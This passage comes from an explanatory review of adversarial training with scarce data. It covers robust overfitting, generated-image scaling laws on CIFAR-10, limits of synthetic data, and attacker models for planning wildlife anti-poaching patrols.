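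### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to keep the network from the epoch with the lowest robust error. Its success casts doubt on several years of apparent progress. TRADES, a 2019 method whose loss function balances ordinary and robust accuracy, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10. With the same architecture and test attack, Rice and colleagues got 42.3% from plain adversarial training by choosing the best checkpoint. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

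Choosing a checkpoint by its test error makes the result look better than it is, so they also tried holding out 1,000 training images for the choice. With a smaller network, this gave a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. They compared other common remedies on the same network:

| Remedy | Best robust error | Final robust error |
|---|---|---|
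| Penalty on absolute weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Masking part of each image | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Blending pairs of images | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra images labelled by another model | 40.2% | 47.1% |

None of these remedies did better on its own than early stopping. Only the 500,000 extra images gave a significant further improvement when combined with early stopping. The final result with these images was poor mainly because robust error fluctuated greatly between epochs.

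Early stopping is harder when examples are very scarce. For a robust error near 47%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 held-out images and about 5 points with 100. Five points is large compared with the 8-point deterioration on CIFAR-10, although comparing checkpoints on the same images is somewhat more precise.

### What causes robust overfitting

One explanation concerns the loss function that the attack algorithm uses. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out that the usual attack maximises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, and that doing so does not always cause a mistake. Suppose there are ten classes and the attack can reach either of two outputs. In the first, the correct class gets a probability of 0.11, one wrong class gets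 0.09 and the rest get 0.10 each, so the classification is correct and the loss is 2.21. In the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and a wrong class gets 0.51, so the classification is wrong and the loss is 0.71. The attack chooses the first output because its loss is higher, even though the network still classifies the input correctly.

In their alternative, the attacker maximises the amount by which a wrong class outscores the correct one, trying each wrong class in turn, while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. The two objectives differ, so the game is not zero-sum. Networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 did not show robust overfitting, and Robey and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is an artefact of the usual loss. But the networks were only about as robust as those from standard methods. The change removes the need to decide when to stop training, but it requires nine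 attacks per image instead of one and does little to close the gap between training and test images.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) also examine the loss function in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, but focus on its effect on the defender. Some classes share visual features, as cars and trucks share wheels. A network that relies on wheels gives some probability to "truck" when it sees a car, which increases the loss under standard labels. Early in training the network learns shared features anyway, because they help to rule out the other classes. Once the loss is low, the easiest way to reduce it further is to drop the shared features.

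Wei and colleagues scored how similar the features used for different classes were. On CIFAR-10 the score rose to 25.6 at the most robust checkpoint and fell to 9.0 by the end of training, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. This is only a correlation, but they also proved, for a simple three-class model, that training against a strong enough attack gives shared features no weight even though using them would improve robust accuracy. Training in that model minimises the average loss over the whole distribution, so there is no sampling error and scarce data cannot be the cause of the harm there.

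The explanation also accounts for why robust overfitting doesn't keep growing with attack strength. It is mild when pixels can shift by 2/255. Between the best and last checkpoints, robust accuracy fell by 5.3 points at 8/255, but by only 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. Networks trained against very strong attacks learned fewer shared features, so they had fewer to lose.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) attributes overfitting to training images that a given type of network cannot learn to classify robustly. For each of four architectures, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks by a variety of robust methods and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified under attack, even at peak robust accuracy. They found 8,979 such images for a small network designed for mobile phones, 5,217 for a medium-sized one, and 1,697 and 1,559 for two large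 ones. If training continues to push the network towards confident answers on such images, the network memorises their noise, and in Lee and Chung's theoretical model this noise eventually overwhelms the useful signal.

They tested the idea through distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a teacher network. The student overfitted less when it copied the best checkpoint of an earlier run, and more when it copied the last checkpoint. Highly robust teachers sometimes made the student worse. The helpful teachers were uncertain about the images the student could not learn.

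On this account, a network can overfit because it is too limited, which reverses the classical argument. Larger networks had far fewer unlearnable images, yet Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting at every width. The two findings are compatible if a few such images are enough to cause harm, as in Lee and Chung's theory.

These explanations may all be partly right. Wei and colleagues and Lee and Chung both describe a network that learns most of what it can, then lowers its training loss in ways that make it perform worse on new images. Early stopping and softer labels reduce the pressure to keep lowering that loss. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) similarly traces ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting to excessive memorisation of particular training patterns. In catastrophic overfitting, which can happen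 when training uses a quick one-step attack, robust accuracy suddenly falls to almost zero.

### A theory in which size hurts

Hassani and Javanmard calculated exactly how robust error depends on model size in a random-features model with N random neurons, where adversarial training adjusts only the last layer. The true rule is a weighted sum of the d inputs plus noise, and the squared weights sum to 1. The attacker can change the input by a vector of length up to ε. Their formula applies when N, d and the number of training examples n are all large, but it closely matched simulations with 100 inputs and 300 examples.

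With almost no attack, error peaked when there were as many neurons as examples and was lowest with unlimited neurons. Stronger attacks moved the peak towards larger models. With three examples per input, no noise and ε up to 0.5, the best model had more neurons than examples, but adding still more neurons made performance worse. In one setting with at least 100 examples per input and ε = 0.1, robust error rose with model size over the whole range.

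When ε was 1 or more, the trained model did worse at every size than always predicting zero. Even the best linear predictor has little advantage over predicting zero, because an attack of length 1 can shift the true rule's output by a full standard deviation. Without noise, the best linear predictor has a squared error under attack of 0.90, compared with 1 for predicting zero, and with a noise variance of 0.5 the advantage almost disappears. Even small estimation errors can then make a model worse than predicting zero.

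The result is compatible with the law of robustness, which applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level. Hassani and Javanmard observe that a robust model may do better if it fits its training data less closely. Their setting also favours small models, because the true rule is linear and random neurons cannot adapt to it. Rice and colleagues found that width had the opposite effect in networks that learn their own features.

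### A theory in which overfitting is harmless

*Benign overfitting* means fitting the training data almost perfectly while still predicting well. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved that it can occur under attack. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how much attention to pay to each. In their simplified version, one patch contains a signal of length μ that identifies the class, and the others contain only random noise with variance σ² per coordinate. The attacker can change each patch by a length of up to τ. The theorem requires the number of dimensions to grow faster than the square of the number of examples, N, so the model is far larger than fitting the data requires.

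The condition on data involves the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = μ/(σ√d), where d is the number of dimensions in a patch. For weak attacks, N × SNR² must exceed a constant, so

$$N \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{\mu^2}$$

Halving the signal quadruples the number of examples required. If this condition holds, training reaches almost zero robust loss, and the robust error on new data is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,\frac{(\mu-\tau)^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

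for some constant C. What matters is the signal that remains after the attack. Once τ reaches μ, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%, however much data it learned from.

Stronger attacks that still leave some signal make the requirement stricter, because they stop the attention mechanism from learning which patch matters and the transformer then behaves like a linear model. N × SNR² must be at least of the order of one divided by the target training loss. For a target of 0.01, that means roughly 100 times as many examples as for a weak attack, ignoring constants.

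Zhang and colleagues trained models on 2 to 22 artificial examples with 1,024 dimensions per patch. Test accuracy under attack went from low to high roughly where N × SNR² crossed a constant, as the theory predicts. Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, with added noise, followed the same pattern. However, the attacks were weak, with a basic strength of 5% of the signal's length.

Memorising noise does little harm in this setting because the noise in a new image is perpendicular to the signal and almost unrelated to the noise in the training images. The training labels are also all correct. If some were wrong, a model that fitted them perfectly would have to contradict the signal near the mislabelled images. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which regression models that fitted substantial noise became steeper and more vulnerable. A defender who learns from unreliable records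 of past attacks may be closer to that case.

### When more data makes things worse

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, proved that more data can hurt adversarially trained models, but their result concerns unaltered test inputs. In the simplest version, each input is a single number with mean 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and a standard deviation of 2. The model multiplies the input by a weight between −1 and 1, and its loss is minus the product of that output and the label. The attacker can shift the input by ε. Adversarial training then multiplies each input by its label, averages the results over the sample, and sets the weight to 1 if the average exceeds ε, to −1 if it is below −ε, and to 0 otherwise.

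The table gives the expected losses for ε = 1.2, calculated from this rule. Lower is better, and always answering zero gives a loss of 0.

| Training examples | Loss on unaltered inputs | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.32 | 0.39 |
| 10 | −0.38 | 0.08 |
| 100 | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 0.0002 |

The attack is stronger than the signal, so the most robust model ignores its input. With more data, training is more likely to find this solution, which lowers the loss under attack but makes predictions on unaltered inputs useless. The solution fits the training objective, and the mistake is to train against an attack that erases the signal.

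Min and colleagues also state that for attacks slightly weaker than the signal, the loss on unaltered inputs falls, rises and falls again as training data increase. The rule above does not reproduce this pattern. When ε is below 1, the loss can only fall, because more data make a weight of 1 more likely and a weight of −1 less likely.

More data can worsen error under attack near the interpolation threshold when a model is fitted to its data exactly. In the linear regression from the start of this section, with 1,000 weights, σ² = 1 and r² = 2, the expected squared error (excluding noise in new outcomes) is 2.0 with 500 examples, 10.2 with 909 and 1.0 with 2,000. The sum of the squared fitted weights also rises from 2.0 to 11.8 between 500 and 909 examples, so an attacker who can change the input by a limited total length does more damage. Penalising large weights, or stopping training before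 the fit is exact, greatly reduces the peak in error.

### Size, training time and attack strength

Among the ways an image classifier that learns its own features can be too complex for its data, training for too long has the best evidence. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on all four of their image datasets, and an earlier checkpoint of the same network always did better than the final one. When they used a quick one-step attack, training for 50 epochs with a suitable schedule of step sizes ended at a robust error of 53.2%, about the same as the 53.7% at the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run.

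Network size matters less, and larger networks usually do better. A medium-sized network trained with TRADES on a short schedule did not overfit, which Rice and colleagues attribute partly to its lower capacity and partly to the schedule, but the larger network still performed better. The clearest evidence that size itself hurts comes from linear and random-features models, in which the learner cannot adapt its features to the problem.

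A stronger training attack makes the data harder to fit, much as shrinking the network does, and Zhang and colleagues' theorem shows that it can greatly increase the number of examples needed. A defender with little data therefore has more to gain from stopping training early and choosing a realistic limit on the attack than from shrinking the network.

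## Making up for missing data in image classification

A defender with too few labelled images can add unlabelled ones or generate new ones with another model. On CIFAR-10, both methods have raised accuracy under attack much more than enlarging the network has.

### Unlabelled images

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon and colleagues (2019) first trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and used it to predict labels for a much larger unlabelled set. They then adversarially trained a second network on both sets, treating the predicted labels as correct. For CIFAR-10, the unlabelled set was 500,000 photographs from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from.

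The method works because ordinary accuracy needs fewer labels than robust accuracy. In the Gaussian model, an input is its label times θ plus noise. With 10,000 coordinates and a noise level of 6, the rule learned from one labelled example mislabels only about 0.3% of inputs. If the learner uses this rule to label 20 more inputs, it usually gets all 20 right, and averaging them then gives the same weights as 20 labelled examples would. Against an attacker who can shift each coordinate by 0.5, this reduces robust error from over 99.9% to about 0.1%, even though the learner was given only one label.

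A few wrong labels do little harm in this model. If 10% of the guessed labels were wrong at random, the signal in the average would shrink by 20%, and the learner would need about 1.6 times as many inputs. Real mistakes are less random. A classifier that mistakes distant aeroplanes for birds passes that mistake on to the robust network. A fraud detector that misses a new kind of attack will label examples of it harmless, so unlabelled traffic may help least with new attacks, which are the most important to catch.

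### Generated images

*Synthetic data* are training examples that a generative model produces. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, records gains in accuracy under attack. Its main test is AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For CIFAR-10, the attacks may change each pixel by up to 8/255. In 2020, a convolutional network with 267 million parameters reached 57.1% robust accuracy using only the labelled images, and 65.9% with extra photographs. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) replaced the extra photographs with 100 million generated images and reached 66.1% with the same architecture. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.7% with 50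 million images from a better generator. Training methods also changed over these years, so the images may not account for the whole gain.

A network with 36 million parameters scored about three points lower than the large one in each of the three cases with extra images. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether extra data make size more useful. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, with and without a million generated images. Without those images, the results depended heavily on the loss function and on whether they averaged the network's weights over the course of training. Adding the images made these choices matter less and network size matter more, as expected from the argument about scarce data.

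Generated images also help models with little built-in structure, such as vision transformers, which impose fewer constraints than convolutional networks and tend to overfit small datasets. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated images in a transformer's training data. The robust accuracies below are for an attack somewhat weaker than AutoAttack.

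| Share of generated images | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.9% | 77.2% |
| 10% | 62.6% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 71.3% | 93.3% |
| 90% | 73.8% | 94.4% |
| 100% | 73.6% | 94.4% |

The transformer's accuracy under AutoAttack also kept rising with longer training, from 71.3% after 2,000 epochs to 72.5% after 6,000, even though Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping. With 50 million training images, the network apparently avoided robust overfitting.

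### A scaling law for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) derived one for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained eight convolutional networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. With few exceptions, a training run used each image only once.

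They also varied image quality by using seven versions of the generators. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when they match. It ranged from 35.54 for the worst images to 1.65 for the best. For N parameters and D training images, they fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

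where L is a loss on test images that combines performance with and without an attack. For perfect images the constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. Image quality changes B and E. For the best generator, the formula gives B = 7.53 and E = 0.56.

The table shows what happens when N grows while D stays fixed. It uses the constants for the best generator and converts loss to robust accuracy as Bartoldson and colleagues did.

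| Parameters | 5 million images | 100 million images |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 56% | 64% |
| 316 million | 63% | 71% |
| Unlimited | 67% | 76% |

With 5 million images, making the network about 50 times larger adds 7 points, and all further growth can add fewer than 5. Even an infinitely large network would do worse with 5 million images than one of 316 million parameters with 100 million. Extra size therefore cannot replace missing data. (The 64% is probably too high, because small networks trained on very large sets did worse than the formula predicts.)

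The formula has no penalty for model size, and the gain from size doesn't depend on the number of images because the two terms are added. It therefore cannot represent a large model failing because data are scarce. In the rule with 100 weights, by contrast, the estimation error grew with the number of weights.

The training runs could hardly have revealed such a penalty. Every network was trained on at least 5 million images, almost all of them only once, so it had little opportunity to memorise them. A defender with a few hundred examples can't use the law to decide how large a model to use.

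### The parallel with bias and variance

The three terms resemble those of the bias-variance decomposition. A/N^α is the loss from having too small a network, much like bias. B/D^β is the loss from having too few examples, much like variance. E is the loss that remains with unlimited network size and data, like noise.

The parallel is loose because variance usually depends on the model as well as the sample, whereas B/D^β is the same for every network size. Bartoldson and colleagues did not measure how predictions change from one training set to another, so part of B/D^β may be bias. Yu and colleagues found that extra images reduce both bias and variance. Because each image appeared only once, a larger D also meant longer training, so B/D^β includes any loss from stopping too soon. E depends on the generator and rises as image quality falls, but the noise in the decomposition is a property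 of the problem.

### When poorer images favour larger networks

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between size and data. The cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D, so a larger network has to train on fewer images. For each generator, they found the run with the lowest loss at each level of computation C, then fitted powers of C to the network sizes and image counts of those runs:

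| Images | Best network size | Best number of images |
|---|---|---|
| Worst generator (FID 35.54) | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |
| Better generator (FID 1.76) | C^0.56 | C^0.43 |

With 100 times more computation, the best network for the poor images would be 29 times larger and would train on 3.5 times as many images. For the better images, it would be 13 times larger and would train on 7 times as many.

In these experiments, unique images were effectively unlimited and computation was scarce. If the network learns little from another poor image, the computation is better spent on parameters. A defender with scarce data cannot get more images however much computation is available, so the exponents do not apply to that case and do not contradict the advice to use simple models when data are poor.

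Poor images also stop helping sooner. A more elaborate formula from the same work includes the point where image quality becomes as much of a limit as the number of images. With the published constants, that point is roughly 300,000 images for the worst generator and more than a billion for the best. The constants are rounded, so these figures are rough, but a bad generator seems unable to make up for missing data however long it runs.

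With good images, earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their computing budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters with the same computation that Wang, Pang and colleagues had used for one of 267 million. The smaller network trained on more images and reached a robust accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the larger one. The formula from Bartoldson and colleagues implies that a network half the best size can reach the same loss with only about 10% more computation, but needs more than twice as many images. Plentiful data can thus make a small model more attractive, especially to a defender who has to run it many times.

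### The record on CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 300 million different generated images, some of them more than once, plus the real ones. It reached 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% against AutoAttack, up from the previous best of 71.07%. Another of their networks reached 71.7% robust accuracy without training directly on any real images.

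Progress has been slow since then. RobustBench still ranked the network first in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranked it first in June. A modified version of the network scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. A large vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 epochs scored 74.97% on AutoAttack, higher than the original network, but the ranking does not include it. The best result is therefore about 74%, or 75% if the unranked transformer counts.

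*Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) reports that all the most robust models on RobustBench use generated images, although these still differ significantly from real images in quality and appearance. The difference seems to matter little for robustness on CIFAR-10, where transformers trained only on generated images did almost as well as those trained on the best mixture of real and generated images.

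### A ceiling near 90%

With perfect images and unlimited model size and data, the scaling law predicts a loss of 0.48, or about 90% robust accuracy. The more elaborate formula predicts a minimum loss of 0.52, or about 87%. With the best real generator, the first formula predicts a ceiling of about 84%.

Bartoldson and colleagues then had three members of their research team classify the 2,629 altered test images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Their accuracy averaged about 64%, 25 percentage points lower than on the original images. If people also correctly classified every altered image that the network got right, their accuracy on the full altered test set would be 90.5%.

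The attack sometimes changed what the picture appeared to show. An altered horse could look like a dog, for example, but "horse" was still the only correct answer on the test. The team judged 727 images invalid because they were too ambiguous or showed the wrong class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

The definition of robust error assumes that every permitted change leaves the correct label unchanged. Where that assumption fails, neither more data nor a better model can help, and the test makes the network look weaker than it is. But the close agreement between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck. Only three people took part, all from the research team. The attack was also aimed at the network, so people would probably do worse against an attack designed to fool them.

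Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching the human level by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading chips. They conclude that further progress needs better training methods, network designs and attack definitions.

### Other evidence on scale

Debenedetti and colleagues were even more pessimistic about computing power. In their experiments, the best robust accuracy grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.01, so ten times more computation would raise an accuracy of 70% only to about 71.6%. The formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts a gain of about 3 points at a similar accuracy if network size and the number of images grow together. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million generated images, which may explain part of the difference. They used the extra computation for larger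 networks, longer training and stronger training attacks.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 existing image classifiers trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They measured how often altering a correctly classified image made a model misclassify it. On average, this failure rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. But larger models usually have more training data. When they fitted both factors together, the effect of data fell to 0.5 points, while the effect of size was still 12.5 points.

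The CIFAR-10 law gives the opposite ranking. Starting from 316 million parameters and 100 million images, using ten times as many images adds about 3.4 points of robust accuracy, while using ten times as many parameters adds about 1.9. The two sets of results measure different kinds of robustness. Zimmerli and colleagues used coloured masks, added objects, blurring and changes of artistic style, and did not search for the alteration most damaging to each model. Their test is closer to measuring robustness against unusual images than against a determined attacker. The models also differed in design and training method, so the fitted effect of size may partly reflect those differences.

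Data quality could also explain why quantity mattered so little. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and failed on 10.3% of altered images. Models trained on about 155 times as many web images were almost as robust.

### Where the generator's knowledge comes from

The generator in the standard CIFAR-10 method learns from the same training images as the classifier. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) confirms that the method requires no additional real data. Generating 50 million images therefore adds no new real-world observations.

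Generated images would be useless in the Gaussian model. If a generator estimates θ from n labelled examples and produces unlimited new inputs around that estimate, averaging those inputs only returns the same estimate. The lower bound that Schmidt and colleagues proved applies to every learner, including one that builds a generator as an intermediate step. Real unlabelled inputs do help in this model because they contain new information about θ.

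The gains on CIFAR-10 therefore imply that the 50,000 training images contained much more information about robust classification than earlier methods extracted. A diffusion model must learn how whole images vary, not only which features separate ten classes. Its design also builds in assumptions about images, such as the importance of nearby pixels. Training the classifier on images sampled from the diffusion model gives it access to what that model has learned, and the constant supply of new images makes memorisation harder.

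Huang and colleagues found that a diffusion model's internal features are useful, as well as the images it generates. They trained classifiers to match those features while also training on generated images, and this consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A simple classifier built on the features alone withstood small attacks better than an ordinary network, but it still needed adversarial training to be competitive. The features and the generated images seem to help in different ways.

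So part of the apparent data shortage on CIFAR-10 was due to a lack of good methods for using the data. This is encouraging for defenders with tens of thousands of examples, but a generator trained on a few hundred has much less to learn from.

### Fields without a good generator

Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, tested generated images with only 362 real photographs of actors and medical manikins with simulated injuries. The task was to recognise five types of trauma for a rescue robot. Four hours of work typically produced only 8 to 16 usable photographs, while each generator the team ran itself could produce at least 2,000 images per class in under 48 hours on a single chip.

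The researchers enlarged the training set to 2,000 images per class with several kinds of image generator, including a large commercial one not trained on their photographs. None consistently did better than AugMix, a method that randomly alters existing images and needs little computation. Some generators reproduced training images or produced near-identical ones, while others distorted anatomy or left out the relevant injury. The most deceptive images looked plausible but showed clean, typical injuries that were easier to classify than real ones.

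Zhang and colleagues measured only ordinary accuracy, on a small set of test images. But images of typical cases would probably help even less against an attacker, who looks for the unusual cases that a classifier gets wrong.

A defender in such a field can still use a model trained on other data. The trauma classifiers used features from DINOv2, so only a small network had to learn from the scarce photographs. Xiong and colleagues also list methods that change the data instead of adding to them, such as discarding unreliable features, reducing the number of dimensions, or learning a representation in which the classes are far apart. But removing features can bring the classes closer together and make an attack easier. Most of the experiments in their survey used images, so the methods may work less well on other kinds of data.

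When researchers understand how the data arise, a simulator can replace a learned generator. Its designers can deliberately vary lighting, pose or background, whereas a generator has to infer the right variations from a few photographs. Particle physicists already train classifiers on simulated collisions. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) altered simulated events to fool such classifiers and used the altered events as extra training data when examples were scarce. They report that this improved performance even on unaltered events.

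The same work also shows how a flawed simulator could mislead a defender. The altered events kept the distribution of each measurement, and the correlations between measurements, almost unchanged. They therefore passed the checks physicists commonly use to compare simulations with real data, yet they changed an average of 89% of the classifier's predictions on a task of recognising Higgs boson events. A simulator could have similar errors that these checks would miss, and a complex model trained on its output could learn them.

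## Predicting poachers from sparse patrol records

Rangers in a wildlife park have only a record of the snares, carcasses and campfires that earlier patrols found. They use this record to build an attacker model, which forecasts where poachers will go, and they plan patrols around the forecast. Several teams have compared simple and complex models on records from the same Ugandan park, so their results can test the argument about scarce data against real opponents.

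### Security games

Researchers usually describe the problem as a *security game*. A defender has K patrols to protect T targets, where K is much smaller than T. In a park, the targets are typically squares one kilometre across. The defender chooses the probability $x_i$ of covering each target i, with a total of at most K, and then draws the patrols at random. The attacker responds by choosing a target. Los Angeles airport and the US air marshals have used such games to plan security.

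A perfectly rational attacker would always choose the target with the highest expected payoff. Real people are less consistent, so most models give every target some probability of attack. The standard model in this field is *subjective utility quantal response* (SUQR):

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\,w_1x_i + w_2R_i + w_3P_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_1x_j + w_2R_j + w_3P_j}}$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that the attacker chooses target i, $R_i$ is the attacker's reward for success there, and $P_i$ is the penalty for getting caught. The defender estimates the three weights from past attacks. The weight on coverage, $w_1$, is normally negative. If it is −4, adding 0.25 to a target's coverage probability cuts its odds of attack relative to any other target by 63%.

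Sinha, Kar and Tambe (2015), in *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, calculated how many recorded attacks are enough to fit two richer models. Generalised SUQR replaces the reward and penalty terms with a separate constant $c_i$ for each target, so the exponent becomes $w_1x_i + c_i$. Their flexible model allows the exponent to be any function of the whole patrol plan whose Lipschitz constant stays below a fixed limit. It can represent a poacher who avoids a cell because patrols have increased in a neighbouring cell. In SUQR, if $w_1$ is negative, more patrols in a neighbouring cell can only increase the predicted chance of an attack.

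Let α be the amount by which the fitted model's average loss exceeds that of the best model of its type, and let δ be the chance of doing worse than this. Ignoring constants, a sufficient number of attacks is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2}\Big(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + C\Big)$$

where C depends on the model. The table gives C for α = 0.1.

| Model | C | T = 3 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised SUQR | T log(T/α) | 10 | 46 |
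| Flexible Lipschitz model | $T^{T+1}/\alpha^T$ | 81,000 | 10²¹ |

The factor 1/α² multiplies both rows by another 100. The omitted constants are large, so the figures show how the requirement grows, not how many attacks a real defender needs. They are also upper limits, so the flexible model may need far fewer attacks than its limit.

In a real park it did. Sinha and colleagues used records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, which they divided into 2,423 cells. Rangers there recorded 655 attacks in 2012. For a park of that size, the flexible model's C has more than 10,000 digits, yet this model predicted the number of attacks in each cell better than SUQR did. Over 100 random splits of the data, its error stayed below 2.15 in 99 of them, compared with 2.47 for generalised SUQR and 2.90 for the standard version. (The error is a difference in log-likelihood, so lower is better.)

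The models' ranking reversed on data from a laboratory game in which paid volunteers chose targets. Sinha and colleagues trained the models on 11 patrol plans with about 40 attacks each and tested them on five other plans. They attribute the flexible model's poor result to the small sample and to the volunteers' simpler behaviour. But the training data included about 440 attacks, not many fewer than the 655 in the park. The number of patrol plans may have mattered more, because the flexible model predicts the response to a new plan from the responses to similar plans, and it had only 11 to work from.

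More data improved predictions slowly. When standard SUQR predicted only whether each cell would be attacked, its error fell from 2.81 with a quarter of the park data to 1.80 with all of it. Sinha and colleagues estimated that two more years of records would reduce it only to 1.64.

### Why past patrols have to vary

Researchers had already noticed that accurate models sometimes led to poor patrols. Sinha and colleagues traced this to the patrols in the training data. A model's accuracy is measured only on the kinds of patrol plan the defender has already tried, but planning requires predicting how poachers would respond to a new one.

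Suppose one patrol has always covered two cells, A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and half of the recorded attacks took place in each. Poachers may like both cells equally and ignore patrols ($w_1$ = 0, with equal constants), or they may strongly prefer cell A but patrols deter them ($w_1$ = −5, with A's constant higher by 2). Both explanations predict an even split under the existing patrols, so they fit the records equally well, and another thousand attacks under the same patrols would not distinguish them.

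The two explanations lead to different predictions for other patrol plans. If poachers ignore patrols, the defender intercepts half of the attacks under any plan, so moving every patrol to cell A does no harm. If patrols deter poachers, this move sends 95% of the attacks to cell B, and the defender intercepts only 5%. A few months of different patrols would solve this problem, but simplifying the model further would not, because it has only two numbers to estimate.

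Sinha and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a defender loses by planning with a learned model. The limit holds only if the records include patrol plans close to the best plan and to the plan the defender eventually chooses. Because nobody knows the best plan in advance, they recommend recording attacks against many different plans, except those the defender already knows to be bad, rather than many attacks against a few plans.

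One term in the limit is proportional to

$$\Delta = (\alpha + \epsilon^*)^{1/3}$$

where ε\* measures how far the best model of the chosen type is from the truth. It is zero if that type of model can describe the attacker exactly. Even then, halving Δ requires an eightfold reduction in α, which takes roughly 64 times as many attacks because the requirement grows with 1/α². A guarantee of good patrols is therefore much more expensive than a guarantee of good predictions.

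### CAPTURE

SUQR assumes that rangers find every sign of poaching, but poachers hide snares in dense vegetation, and patrols miss many of them. In 2016, Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues, in *CAPTURE*, introduced a model with two layers to deal with this. One layer gives the probability that poachers attack cell i in period t:

$$P(a_{t,i}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\cdot[a_{t-1,i},\;c_{t,i},\;z_i,\;1]}}$$

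Here $a_{t-1,i}$ records whether poachers attacked the cell in the previous period, $c_{t,i}$ is patrol coverage, $z_i$ lists features such as animal density and distance to a road, and λ contains the weights. The other layer gives the probability that rangers detect an attack if there is one. This probability depends on coverage and the same features. With seven features, the attack layer has ten weights and the detection layer has eight.

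Patrol records omit the attacks that rangers missed, so the fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, alternates between estimating those attacks from the current weights and adjusting the weights to fit the estimates.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CAPTURE on 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park. They measured how often each model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen cell with recorded poaching than to one without. Guessing would be right half the time, a result of 0.5. CAPTURE, the richer model, averaged about 0.75 for commercial poaching and 0.74 for other poaching, while SUQR, logistic regression and a support vector machine (a standard flexible classifier) all scored between 0.51 and 0.59.

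Its weights were unstable, however. For one type of poaching in one season, the weight on patrol coverage was −1.78 in 2013 and −17.39 in 2014. Raising coverage by 0.1 would cut the odds of an attack by 16% according to the 2013 weight and by 82% according to the 2014 weight. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as a change in how poachers responded to rangers. But they fitted the model to four years of records each time, and the 2013 and 2014 fits shared three of those years, so a tenfold change looks more like high variance.

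### Decision trees in Queen Elizabeth National Park

A year later, some of the same researchers reported in *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (Kar, Ford and colleagues) that much simpler models had beaten CAPTURE. They used decision trees, which classify a cell by applying a series of tests, such as whether it is near a road and whether its animal density is high. Their system, INTERCEPT, takes a majority vote of five trees. Two of the trees also use a feature that marks cells next to several others where an earlier tree predicted attacks, since crime tends to cluster. Two more are penalised less for false alarms during training, because a cell without recorded poaching may contain snares that rangers missed.

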